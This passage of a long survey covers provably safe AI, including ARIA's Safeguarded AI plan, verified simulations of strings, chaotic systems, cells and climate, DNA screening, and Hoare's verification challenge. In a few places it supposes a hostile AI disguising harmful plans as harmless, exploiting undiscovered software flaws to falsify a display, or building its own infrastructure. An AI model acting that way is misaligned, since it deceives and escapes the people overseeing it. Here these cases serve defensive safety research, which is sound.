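| World model | an AI simulator that nobody can inspect | models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
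| Safety specification | plain English that an AI interprets | handwritten formal rules for a few properties | everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | improvised tests | tests that would eventually cover every input if they ran forever | a proved bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The second-strongest kind of world model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. As with refinement in seL4, anything that physics allows must also be possible in the simpler model. A system can combine levels, for example a rigorous model of its sensors with a much looser one of the people around it.

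Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a specification:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

Because of this comparison, accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the AI, so the result depends heavily on what "nothing" means. Suppose an AI replaces the people who balance a power grid. If "nothing" means that nobody balances it, the AI is compared with a national blackout that harms almost everyone. The AI could then harm hardly anyone in this sense, and even a terrible controller might pass. Comparing the AI with the existing operators would avoid this problem. The formula also treats an accident with one victim the same as one with a thousand.

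Some uncertainties have no agreed probability. Dalrymple's proposal handles them with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the proof has to hold for every distribution in the set. If experts agree only that a sensor misses a person between once in a million times and once in 100,000, the proof must use the worse figure. One version of this mathematics is called infra-Bayesianism. The hope is that a harmful plan, even one that a hostile AI designed to look harmless, will look dangerous under at least one of the distributions and therefore fail. The set has to be wide enough to include the truth, but if it is too wide, useful plans fail as well.

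### Four hypotheses

According to davidad, the full plan works if four hypotheses are true. The most demanding, scientific sufficiency, is that people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that they understand as well as they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie add that computers must be able to run it at a reasonable cost. They saw large obstacles, because much scientific knowledge is not in a form that a computer can use and they knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory, said that only three people fully understood it.

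Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie report this claim without a cost breakdown. AI has since made it more plausible in one respect, by making formal text much cheaper to write. The cost of validating a model of a river or a market has not fallen in the same way, and it could easily be the larger expense.

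Model-checking feasibility means that an automatic checker can prove strong enough bounds on what a trained AI will do in the model. AI may help the checker search, but it must not be able to affect whether the answer is correct. Kolly and Segerie report that the largest neural networks people could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But model checking worked only in simple environments for AIs that act over time.

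The AI-written proofs of 2026 are strong evidence for this hypothesis about ordinary software, but weaker evidence about neural networks that control physical machines. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of ARIA's plan, she accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes to use certificates instead, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check.

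One kind of certificate is a quantity B that is at most zero at the start, is positive in every unsafe state, and can never rise above zero. For the braking robot, B can be the distance it needs minus the distance it has. At speed v, the robot needs v²/8 metres to stop, and the person can walk v/2 metres in the meantime, so

B = v²/8 + v/2 − d,

where d is the actual distance. While the robot brakes, d shrinks by at most v + 2 metres per second. The needed distance shrinks at least that fast, so B cannot become positive. Checking this takes a line of calculus. For a complicated machine, an AI could train a neural network to serve as B, and a small trusted program would check it.

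Deontic sufficiency means that meeting a list of conditions that people can understand would be enough to rule out catastrophe. Dalrymple compares this to protecting your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, which you can do without knowing anything about music. He wanted to base the conditions on boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as those of a person's body. He thought this could cover violence and pandemics, but probably not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. He was optimistic that such conditions would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie worry about relying on them for decades.

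The fourth hypothesis is that developers can train AIs to finish within a time limit, for example by making the reward negative after a deadline. davidad was fairly confident of this one.

He also argued that if any of the hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because nobody releases the AI without a proof, but less so for scientific sufficiency. If the model omits a danger nobody has thought of, the AI can cause harm even if the proof succeeds. Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesianism does not solve this problem of unknown unknowns.

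### How small risks add up

A bound that sounds strict can be weak if it applies to each step separately. Suppose the chance of harm in each step is at most p, whatever happened before. The chance of completing n steps without harm is then at least (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of harm is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, this ceiling is 63% after a million steps. Lowering it to 1% requires a p of about one in 100 million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million steps in only 28 hours, and the Airbus control loop reaches that number in less than three.

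| Chance of harm per step, at most | Ceiling after a million steps | Ceiling after a year at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 3% |

The true risk may be far below these ceilings, but the proof does not show that it is. The warehouse proof avoids the problem because it rules out harm in the model for any number of steps. Dalrymple's condition also limits the risk over a whole course of events.

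Errors in the model can still add up. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula to them. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan that is proven safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. It is hard to show by testing that ε is tiny. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100 million, one would need about 300 million steps without an error. That would take the robot almost a year, and the result would apply only to similar conditions. Many errors also occur often. For example, if the floor is more slippery than the model allows, the model is wrong from the first step.

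Dalrymple and colleagues suggest releasing an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each proof easier and gives people a chance to correct the model. The risk still adds up over successive periods unless those corrections reduce it.

### Objections to the world model

The most general objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so if dangerous AIs are possible, good enough models must be possible too. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the plan needs a model that people can audit, and an AI's knowledge of the world may be accurate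 but impossible for people to inspect. They acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling people.

Unknown software flaws are a more specific problem. A reader of Kolly and Segerie asked about the modest goal of ensuring that a screen always correctly shows which Python program a computer is running. An AI might use an undiscovered flaw to falsify the display. The reader asked whether the model would have to include every such flaw, or whether someone would have to verify all the software and hardware.

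Supporters of the plan answered that the model can be coarse and conservative. It does not have to include the flaws if it treats any unfamiliar action as a possible attack. The proof is then about the AI's actions rather than the computer. An AI might be allowed to write numbers to its own file but not to send an oddly formatted network message, because the message might trigger a flaw that the model leaves out. The reader agreed that this would be easier, but doubted that an AI under such rules could do useful work at a competitive cost. The AI-written proofs of 2026 make the other option, verifying the software, much more realistic than it was in 2023. But a whole computer also needs a verified operating system, drivers and processor, and nobody has verified all of these for a machine in ordinary use.

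Chemistry raises a similar difficulty. Kolly and Segerie write that the model needs only quantum chemistry and the levels above it, because a cautious AI would avoid risky physics experiments. A critic with years of experience in quantum chemistry replied that even this would take an enormous amount of work. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and simulations cannot reliably predict whether a material is a superconductor. The critic did not think this ruled out the whole plan. An AI could propose a recipe and describe its expected effects, and people could test it in isolation. A cautious model could also contain safe limits for well-studied materials and reject every plan that relies on other materials. This would allow an AI to build a bridge from ordinary steel but prevent it from using a new catalyst, even a harmless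 one.

Another critic thought it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought the plan would need to achieve at least that to be useful. As in the warehouse, fences, speed limits and emergency stops can protect the workers without a detailed model of the factory. But the factory's products leave the building. To prove that they will not hurt anyone, the model would have to cover every place where people might use them. Otherwise, the specification would have to exclude harm caused by the products.

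In all these cases, caution protects people only by restricting what the AI does. If the set of models includes the truth, rejecting any action whose risk the proof cannot bound is safe, even if the models are coarse. How much useful work the AI could still do is an empirical question. Dalrymple set a rough target that AI with such guarantees should provide more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

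Prototypes would be the natural way to find out, but critics have complained that there were too few. The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's explanation included a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" as an early project, with the first stage planned for the third quarter of 2023. Someone who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year could not work out what this meant. About two years after the roadmap appeared, one of the plan's early supporters still knew of no public version of the toy and called the lack of prototypes the greatest concern about the plan. ARIA later asked for small, self-contained prototypes in environments such as Atari games.

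### What ARIA built, dropped and redirected

ARIA's programme originally had three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AIs that could use the tools, and applications. Dalrymple's criteria for the applications avoided the hardest parts of scientific sufficiency. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon being modelled and be able to measure it, and small differences in the starting conditions should not make it unpredictable. Even complete success would therefore not have shown whether people can model less well-understood parts of the world.

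Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a project on the supply of medicines, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications for its main funding closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, so there was little point in paying a team to develop those skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

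ARIA then turned the applications towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems. The first-phase projects continued, but Dalrymple had described that phase in his thesis as part-time work to gather requirements and draft models by hand. The cancelled phase was meant to lead towards a working system. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which made better defences urgent. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

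The programme now supports eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, had suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These projects are much closer to seL4 and the Signal proofs than to a model of the world. The change makes sense because AI has proved good at verifying software and attacks on software are a pressing danger, but the programme no longer directly tests the original plan's most doubtful hypothesis.

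Some work on world models continues, including theory projects that ARIA lists at the universities of Bristol and Sussex. Ammann wants a common mathematical language in which people can combine differential equations, random events, software and neural networks. She compares this idea to the relational model of 1970, on which most later databases are based. For subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still describe the world inaccurately. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

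### The Gaia Network

In December 2023, a group of software developers proposed the Gaia Network, a more gradual route that starts with many small programs instead of a single world model. Each program models one thing, such as a farm, and receives data from it. The program predicts what will happen, recommends actions, and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. When there are several models of the same farm, users choose the one that predicts best. The programs also share information, so data from one farm can improve estimates of soil carbon on another.

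The designers use ordinary Bayesian probability without formal proofs, although they think the network could adopt stricter methods later. They report that a pilot project for farms and land restoration worked well, but the pilot did not include the planned systems for pricing knowledge and deciding which models to trust. A sceptic asked what anyone would gain by joining the network instead of building the same tools separately. One supporter conceded that there would be little or no advantage while the network was small.

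Gaia's strength is validation, because each model is constantly tested against new data from the thing it describes. This works best for events that happen often. If a model has predicted ten harvests correctly, there is some reason to trust its prediction of the eleventh, but ten harvests provide almost no information about a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance. Dalrymple's proofs were meant to bound that risk, and Gaia has nothing comparable.

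## Simulations of cells, weather and climate

Davidad's plan needs formal models of the world that people can trust. Science already has very detailed simulations. To trust one, people need to know whether the program solves its equations correctly, how far its answer can be from the exact solution, and whether the equations describe the world. The first two are questions of verification, and researchers have answered both with machine-checked proofs for a few small programs. The third is a question of validation, which a proof cannot settle.

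### A vibrating string

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, verified a C program that simulates a string fixed at both ends, like a guitar string. A computer can't follow infinitely many points, so the program uses points a distance Δx apart and computes their heights at moments Δt apart. The rule for each point is

next = 2·now − previous + a·(left − 2·now + right), with a = (c·Δt/Δx)²,

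where "now" and "previous" are the point's last two heights, "left" and "right" are its neighbours' current heights, and c is the speed of the wave.

A perfect implementation of this rule can still give nonsense. Suppose the wave travels two spaces per step, so a = 4, and a small error alternates between +e and −e from one point to the next. At a point with error +e, the bracket equals −4e, so the next error is 2e + 4(−4e) = −14e, minus the error one step earlier. The error grows almost 14-fold at every step, and a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1 after 14 steps. The theorem therefore requires the wave to travel less than one space per step.

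Under this condition, and if the exact solution is smooth enough, the total error is at most

A·(Δx² + Δt²) + B/Δt²,

where A and B depend on the string and on how long the simulation runs. The first term comes from using finite steps and the second from rounding. Halving both spacings cuts the first term to a quarter but quadruples the second, so beyond some point a finer grid makes the bound worse. Textbooks usually leave A unspecified, but Rocq extracted a formula for it from the proof.

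The rounding term was the harder one. If every rounding error had the worst possible effect on the next step, the bound would roughly double each time and be useless after about 50 steps. Boldo and colleagues instead treated each rounding error as a tiny tap on the string. The effects of the taps add up, and each grows only in proportion to the time since the tap. After k steps the rounding error is at most

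78·2⁻⁵³·(k + 1)·(k + 2).

For a string that never moves more than 1 unit from rest, this is below 10⁻⁸ after a thousand steps and about 0.009 after a million. One lemma in this argument has only a pen-and-paper proof, because a formal proof would have needed a lot of extra mathematics.

The verification tools generated 149 claims about the program. Automatic solvers proved 117, and the researchers proved the other 32 in Rocq. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) calls the total effort "huge, if not frightening". It took several person-months and over 16,000 lines of Rocq to verify a few tens of lines of C, which is hundreds of lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 in 2009. The researchers had no plans to repeat the exercise for other equations chosen at random.

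It would take less effort today. About half of the proof that the method converges was reusable, and Boldo and colleagues hoped that someone would formalise the Lax equivalence theorem, which reduces such proofs to two simpler checks. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) did so. AI agents have since written proofs hundreds of times as long as this one.

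Boldo and colleagues explicitly set aside the third question, whether the equation fits a real string. The equation ignores friction, so a plucked string would vibrate at full strength forever, while a real guitar string soon falls silent. The error bound still holds, but it limits how far the computed result can be from the equation's solution, not from the motion of a real string.

### The Lorenz equations

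Errors in the string simulation grow slowly. In the atmosphere they grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this in 1963 in a drastically simplified model of moving air:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

Here x is the speed at which the air circulates, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking air, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different values, but the values stay within a limited region. Around 2000, the mathematician Warwick Tucker became the first to prove that the system is chaotic, with the help of a C++ program. He later found and fixed bugs in that program.

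*A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler 2018) redid the numerical part with a program verified in Isabelle. The proof uses a flat region N that trajectories keep crossing. For each of 400 small rectangles, the program computes, step by step, an enclosure that must contain every trajectory starting in that rectangle. When the enclosure returns to the plane of N, the program checks that it lies inside N. If every check succeeds, then by induction a trajectory that starts in N returns to N again and again, except for trajectories that run into the origin, which the theorem excludes. N therefore has the same role as an invariant in the seL4 proof.

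The program also tracks small differences between neighbouring trajectories and proves lower bounds on how much they grow. Immler therefore certified both that the system stays within a bounded region and that small errors grow.

| | Lines | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker's solver in C++, without its library | 3,800 | 30 hours |
| Immler's Isabelle development | about 45,000, of which 3,000 are specific to Lorenz | 132 hours |

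A verified program that takes less than five times as long as an unverified one is fast enough for most research. The proof is still incomplete, however. Near the origin, trajectories can slow down so much that stepping through time never finishes, so Tucker used formulas to describe them in a small cube there. Immler assumes these formulas without proof because formalising them would mean working through more than 24 pages of difficult mathematics. Immler also left the last step, from the numerical results to chaos in the full mathematical sense, for future work.

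*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, Tucker's own article, adds that the result still holds under small changes to the equations' coefficients. This matters for any model of nature, because nobody measures a coefficient exactly.

Extending the method to a weather model is much harder. Dividing the range of each of three variables into 20 intervals gives 8,000 boxes, but 100 variables would give about 10¹³⁰, and weather models have many millions of variables. A proof for such a model would need a better method than covering the space with boxes.

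### Why forecasts expire

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If it starts at a fraction e of the largest possible error, it reaches full size after

2·log₂(1/e) days.

If errors double every two days, an error of one millionth reaches full size in about 40 days, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Measurements a million times better would add only another 40 days. Even with perfect measurements, ordinary double-precision arithmetic introduces relative errors of about 2⁻⁵³, which would reach full size after 106 days. Real forecasts start with errors far larger than a millionth, and meteorologists usually put the practical limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

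Verification cannot remove this limit. A proof could show that the code has no bugs and that its error bound is correct, but after a few months that bound would be as wide as the full range of possible weather. If a plan's safety depends on whether it rains in a particular town next spring, no useful proof can show that the plan is safe, however good the model is.

### Bounds that last longer

Some statements about a chaotic system stay true indefinitely because they do not depend on where exactly the system is. The Lorenz equations provide a short example. Let D be the distance from the point (0, 0, 38), so D² = x² + y² + (z − 38)². Inserting the three equations and simplifying gives

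½·d(D²)/dt ≈ 963 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)·(z − 19)².

Wherever D = 40, the right-hand side is negative, so D is shrinking. A trajectory that starts within 40 units of the point therefore always stays within 40 units of it. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and no simulation. It covers every starting point within that distance, so imprecise measurements don't weaken it.

Bounds on averages can even become tighter with time. Inside the ball, z lies between −2 and 78, so it can't change by more than 80. Over a period T, its average rate of change is therefore at most 80/T. That rate is x·y − (8/3)·z, so the average of x·y must be within 80/T of 8/3 times the average of z. After 1,000 units of time, when nobody can say where the trajectory is, the two still agree to within 0.08.

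Conservation laws work in a similar way. The heat stored in the oceans, land and air changes only by the difference between incoming and outgoing energy. If the stored heat stays within limits for centuries, the two flows must nearly balance on average, whatever the weather does. This is one reason scientists can say something about the climate of 2100 without forecasting its daily weather.

Epidemics provide another example. In the standard SIR model, S people can still catch the disease, I are infected and R have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

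dI/dt = (β·S − γ)·I,

where β describes how easily the disease spreads and γ how quickly people recover. S can only fall. Once it drops below γ/β, the number of infected people falls too, and it keeps falling even if nobody knows how many people are infected. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) brings this kind of reasoning about the SIR model into Isabelle.

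Such bounds are more useful than forecasts for a safety proof, which usually has to show that a quantity can never cross a limit. But they still depend on the equations. If immunity wears off, S can rise again, and the theorem about the SIR model no longer describes the epidemic. No full weather or climate model seems to have a machine-checked bound of this kind.

### A bacterium with fewer than 500 genes

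Biologists' most complete cell simulation is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to fewer than 500 genes, compared with more than 20,000 in a human cell. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the bacterium's life in three dimensions.

University of Illinois' *Researchers simulate behavior of living 'minimal cell' in three dimensions* calls the simulation a kinetic model, which means that it tracks how molecules spread through the cell and react when they meet. It did not follow atoms one by one, though people sometimes describe it as a simulation of two billion atoms. Salian's *NVIDIA GPUs Enable Simulation of a Living Cell* quotes the team's leader, Zaida Luthey-Schulten, as saying that even a minimal cell requires that many. One of the researchers said an atom-by-atom calculation would take years.

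According to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, the model divides space into cubes 8 nanometres wide. A cell with a radius of 200 nanometres contains about 65,000 of these cubes, each with room for roughly 30,000 atoms. The model can cover a whole cell cycle because it leaves out the detailed forces between molecules.

Models that include those forces cover far shorter times:

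| Model | Detail | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a bacterium's interior, 2016 | 103 million individual atoms | 20 nanoseconds |
| Minimal cell, 2022 | reactions in 8-nanometre cubes | 20 minutes |
| Minimal cell, 2026 | reactions, a moving chromosome and a changing cell shape | 105 minutes |

The 2016 figures come from *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics in atomistic model*. A full cell cycle is about 300 billion times as long as that run. Researchers are trying to close the gap by representing several atoms as one bead. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) showed how to build such a model of the whole bacterium. A 2026 version, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, contains 7,193 proteins but has only half the diameter of a typical cell, to keep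 the computing manageable.

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended the kinetic model to the complete cell cycle, including growth, DNA replication and division. Chance affects every reaction, so no two simulated cells are alike, but on average the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one (University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). One run takes six days on two graphics processors, one of which handles only the DNA. A follow-up study, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, uses the average of 50 such runs.

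This match is impressive, but it is observational evidence, not a proof. The team also used experiments to guide the model. For example, microscope images constrain how the simulated cell grows, so reproducing that growth is weaker evidence than matching a quantity the team did not use to build the model. The match also concerns one bacterium under laboratory conditions and does not bound what the cell might do in untested conditions.

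### A million lines of climate code

Climate models contain from several hundred thousand to more than a million lines of code, mostly in Fortran. In 2012 the computer scientists Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook examined bug reports and fixes for three leading models and found fewer defects per line than in well-known open-source projects of similar size.

That is reassuring about the people who write the code, but the study could count only defects that somebody had noticed. Mistakes are harder to notice in a climate model than in most software. A mistake that makes clouds slightly too bright looks like an ordinary imperfection of the model, and scientists may compensate by adjusting another number.

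A proof that such a program never divides by zero or reads outside an array looks feasible, given what Astrée achieved on avionics programs and what AI agents achieved in 2026. Functional correctness is harder to prove because parts of the program have no independent specification. The equations for moving air come from physics, and one could in principle prove an error bound for them, as Boldo and colleagues did for the string. But many clouds are much smaller than the model's grid cells, so scientists write approximate formulas for their combined effect, and the formula in the code is often the only precise description of those parts. A proof would show that the code computes the formula, which few people doubt, but would leave open whether the formula is right.

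### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

In 1994 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette and the hydrologist Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant showing that the model is true, which is closer to what engineers call validation. Natural systems are open, unlike mathematical systems, whose definitions contain everything that matters. A groundwater model, for example, depends on how easily water flows through the rock at every point, but geologists can measure this only where they drill.

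A model whose predictions come true may still be false, because a different model may make the same predictions. Suppose a modeller adjusts a groundwater model until it reproduces the steady water levels in every well. Doubling both the rainfall that reaches the groundwater and the ease with which water flows through the rock leaves those levels unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. But in the doubled version the water moves twice as fast, so pollution from a landfill would reach a town's well in half the time.

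Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model to varying degrees but never prove it true. They thought models were most useful for exploring what might happen and finding out which measurements to make next.

Their argument is correct, but it rules out less than it may seem to. Engineers can't establish the truth of their models of steel either, yet the bridges they design with those models mostly stand. A proof can also cover both versions of the groundwater model at once. If pollution takes at least 30 years to reach the well for every combination of values that fits the data, it doesn't matter which combination is right. As with the sets of models in Dalrymple's proposal, this fails if the truth lies outside the set, for example because nobody knew about a crack in the rock. Computation can't rule that out, so somebody has to inspect the site.

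### Three objections to physical guarantees

Some researchers hope for guarantees about the physical world that hold even against a hostile superintelligence. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a plan he developed with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They want harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break. People would write a specification, and a powerful AI would produce a tool together with a proof that the tool meets it. Nobody would have to understand the tool, because a simple program could check the proof. Tegmark mentions a proof checker with only 350 lines of Python.

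Tegmark's much more modest example is a neural network that learned to add binary numbers. Another program extracted the method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the method adds any two numbers correctly. The example shows that people can sometimes turn a learned skill into verified code, but addition has a perfect specification, so the example provides no evidence about modelling the world.

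One critic of this plan and of Dalrymple's raised three objections. The first is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to check its software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the historical failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

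The second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. The critic argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. The Illinois model, running on two processors, is about 80 times slower than the real bacterium. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, so even if each were as simple as that bacterium, simulating the body in real time would take nearly six million billion processors. Disinformation may be even harder to model, since its effect depends on who reads it and where.

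Finally, even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

These objections are convincing against exact prediction but weaker against bounds. The ball around the Lorenz system covers every starting point inside it, so the bound holds even when data are missing. The warehouse robot stops in time without a model of anyone's brain. But nobody knows a simple bound that would rule out the harm in any of the critic's examples. No quantity like D is known for a virus in a human body, and one may not exist.

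### Designing things so that proofs are possible

Omohundro's main reply is that people should design systems whose safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove that existing ones are safe. Programmers already do this with software, for example in Airbus's restricted C. The same approach could work for some physical systems, such as a factory robot behind a fence.

Omohundro also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary life, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover all the energies people encounter. Engineering has its own formal models, and researchers have begun to write some of them in Lean. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of someone with a doctorate by 2026, and they turned out to be right.

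Knowing the fundamental laws is not enough, though. In the debate that followed, one participant argued that nobody could work out from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under high pressure, without ever having seen ice. Scientists use experiments to choose their approximations, and engineers add safety margins for effects they cannot calculate. Another participant thought a large enough computer could derive the freezing point from the known laws, but agreed that this would probably not help with formal verification. The approximations matter more than the laws for a proof, because the proof would use them and need an error bound for each.

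Omohundro's aims are also narrower than the talk of physical impossibility suggests. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure, such as cryptographic keys and the chips that run AI. Much of that is software and digital hardware, for which good models exist. Protecting it would be at most a partial defence, since a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

### Screening DNA

The dispute is clearest for machines that make DNA to order. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticised the idea that such a machine should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. He estimates that proving a sequence safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists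 do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

This is right about the broad goal. Dalrymple and colleagues did suggest bounding the risk that a given sequence has harmful uses, and no existing model of biology could support such a bound. But supporters replied that the proposals also include a much narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A simple version might be:

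For every order s, if s contains a stretch of 50 letters that appears on the list L, the machine refuses to make s.

The theorem is a statement about text, so its proof needs no biology, and it is easier than many of the proofs that Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. Experts have to supply the biology by compiling and updating the list of dangerous sequences. The theorem guarantees that no bug or unusual input will let a listed sequence through. It does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list, so it falls well short of guaranteeing safety.

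Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that someone who proves an AI safe in a model still has to convince others that the model matches the world, so the proof doesn't settle whether the AI is safe in practice. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. For DNA screening, a proof is still useful, because checking a list is easier than checking a program and a list together. For a model of the human body, nearly all the difficulty would remain.

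Two further arguments in the talk concern AI itself. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle, and proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact may be irrelevant. Using AI only to write verified tools does not avoid the problem, because anyone can turn a tool that recommends the best next action into an agent by putting it in a loop that carries out each recommendation.

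Even the narrow theorem about DNA describes a design, and a customer's machine may not match it. The wiring may differ from the plans, or someone may have replaced the chip that holds the list. Tamper sensors that erase the machine's secret keys would make replacing the chip harder, but someone has to inspect the sensors too. Although a mathematician can check the proof from anywhere, someone has to open the machine to find out whether the proof applies to it. The critic concludes that physical guarantees will always need continuing inspections.

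## Whether such projects need more mature institutions

Some people worry that institutions are not ready for such projects even where the mathematics is. Verifying millions of lines of code, or a model of part of the world, takes trained people, common standards, years of funding and some agreement about what to prove. The computer scientist Tony Hoare tried to organise much of this from 2003 onwards, so his attempt is a useful test of whether the worry is justified.

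### A plan for a million verified lines

Hoare, whose logic of preconditions and postconditions underlies tools such as Dafny, proposed that researchers jointly build a program verifier and test it on real software. *Verified software* (Hoare and Misra, 2005) set a target of more than a million lines of verified code, spread across hundreds of programs of 1,000 to 100,000 lines each. These would include smart-card software, a compiler, an embedded operating system and perhaps parts of the Apache web server. Researchers would keep the programs and their specifications in a shared repository. A program could enter with a proof of a modest property, such as the absence of buffer overflows, and move up as people proved more about it.

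The main project would take 15 years. In the first five, researchers would fill the repository, verify some of the smaller programs and enable their tools to exchange files. They would integrate the tools more closely in the next five years and verify large programs together in the last five. Hoare and Misra estimated a total of more than 1,000 person-years, with a little over half spent on verifying the code. That is roughly 2,000 lines per person-year. The seL4 team later managed about 435, counting the time it spent on tools, although it proved a stronger property than the plan required of every program.

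Hoare's model was the Human Genome Project, which had achieved a goal that scientists working separately would not have reached. *Workshop on The Verification Grand Challenge* (Morrisett, 2005) records the discussion when Hoare presented this comparison at a planning meeting. Ed Clarke, a pioneer of model checking, pointed out that the genome researchers could promise politicians a cure for cancer, whereas software errors are intermittent and people deal with them by restarting the computer.

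### What the challenge delivered

Clarke was right to worry about funding. In *Celebrating Tony Hoare’s mark on computer science*, written after Hoare's death in March, Meyer (2026) concludes that the original idea "did not pan out" because governments never funded it on the scale Hoare wanted. But Meyer, who co-edited the proceedings of the project's first conference, also credits Hoare with a revival of interest that led to many smaller projects and a series of powerful tools.

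*Verification Challenges* (Woodcock, 2019) gives a more favourable account. Woodcock, who championed the British part of the challenge with Hoare, lists seven pilot projects, including a pacemaker, a file store for NASA and software for auctioning radio spectrum. The best known was Mondex, a smart card that holds electronic cash. In the 1990s, its developers produced 400 pages of specifications, designs and handwritten proofs showing that nobody could counterfeit the money. They thought then that a machine-checked proof would cost too much. In 2006 the challenge invited researchers to produce one, and Woodcock lists 18 methods that teams applied. The participation was impressive, but it was not the convergence Hoare and Misra had hoped for.

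The largest pilot targeted Microsoft's Hyper-V, which had 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly code. Woodcock does not say how much of this code Microsoft verified. The project's tools relied on Z3, an automatic solver that researchers and companies have since used for many other purposes. Woodcock also names nine organisations that used formal methods in 2002 and 51 that did so in 2019. Neither list is systematic, and some of the growth would surely have happened without Hoare.

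The shared Verified Software Repository fared worse, and its home page was last updated on 20 July 2009, nine days before the seL4 team finished its proof. One of the project's criteria for success, set out in the repository's *GC6*, was a convincing verification of something substantial, such as a web server or an operating-system kernel. seL4 arguably met that criterion, but a single team in Australia did the work, without the international organisation that Hoare had planned.

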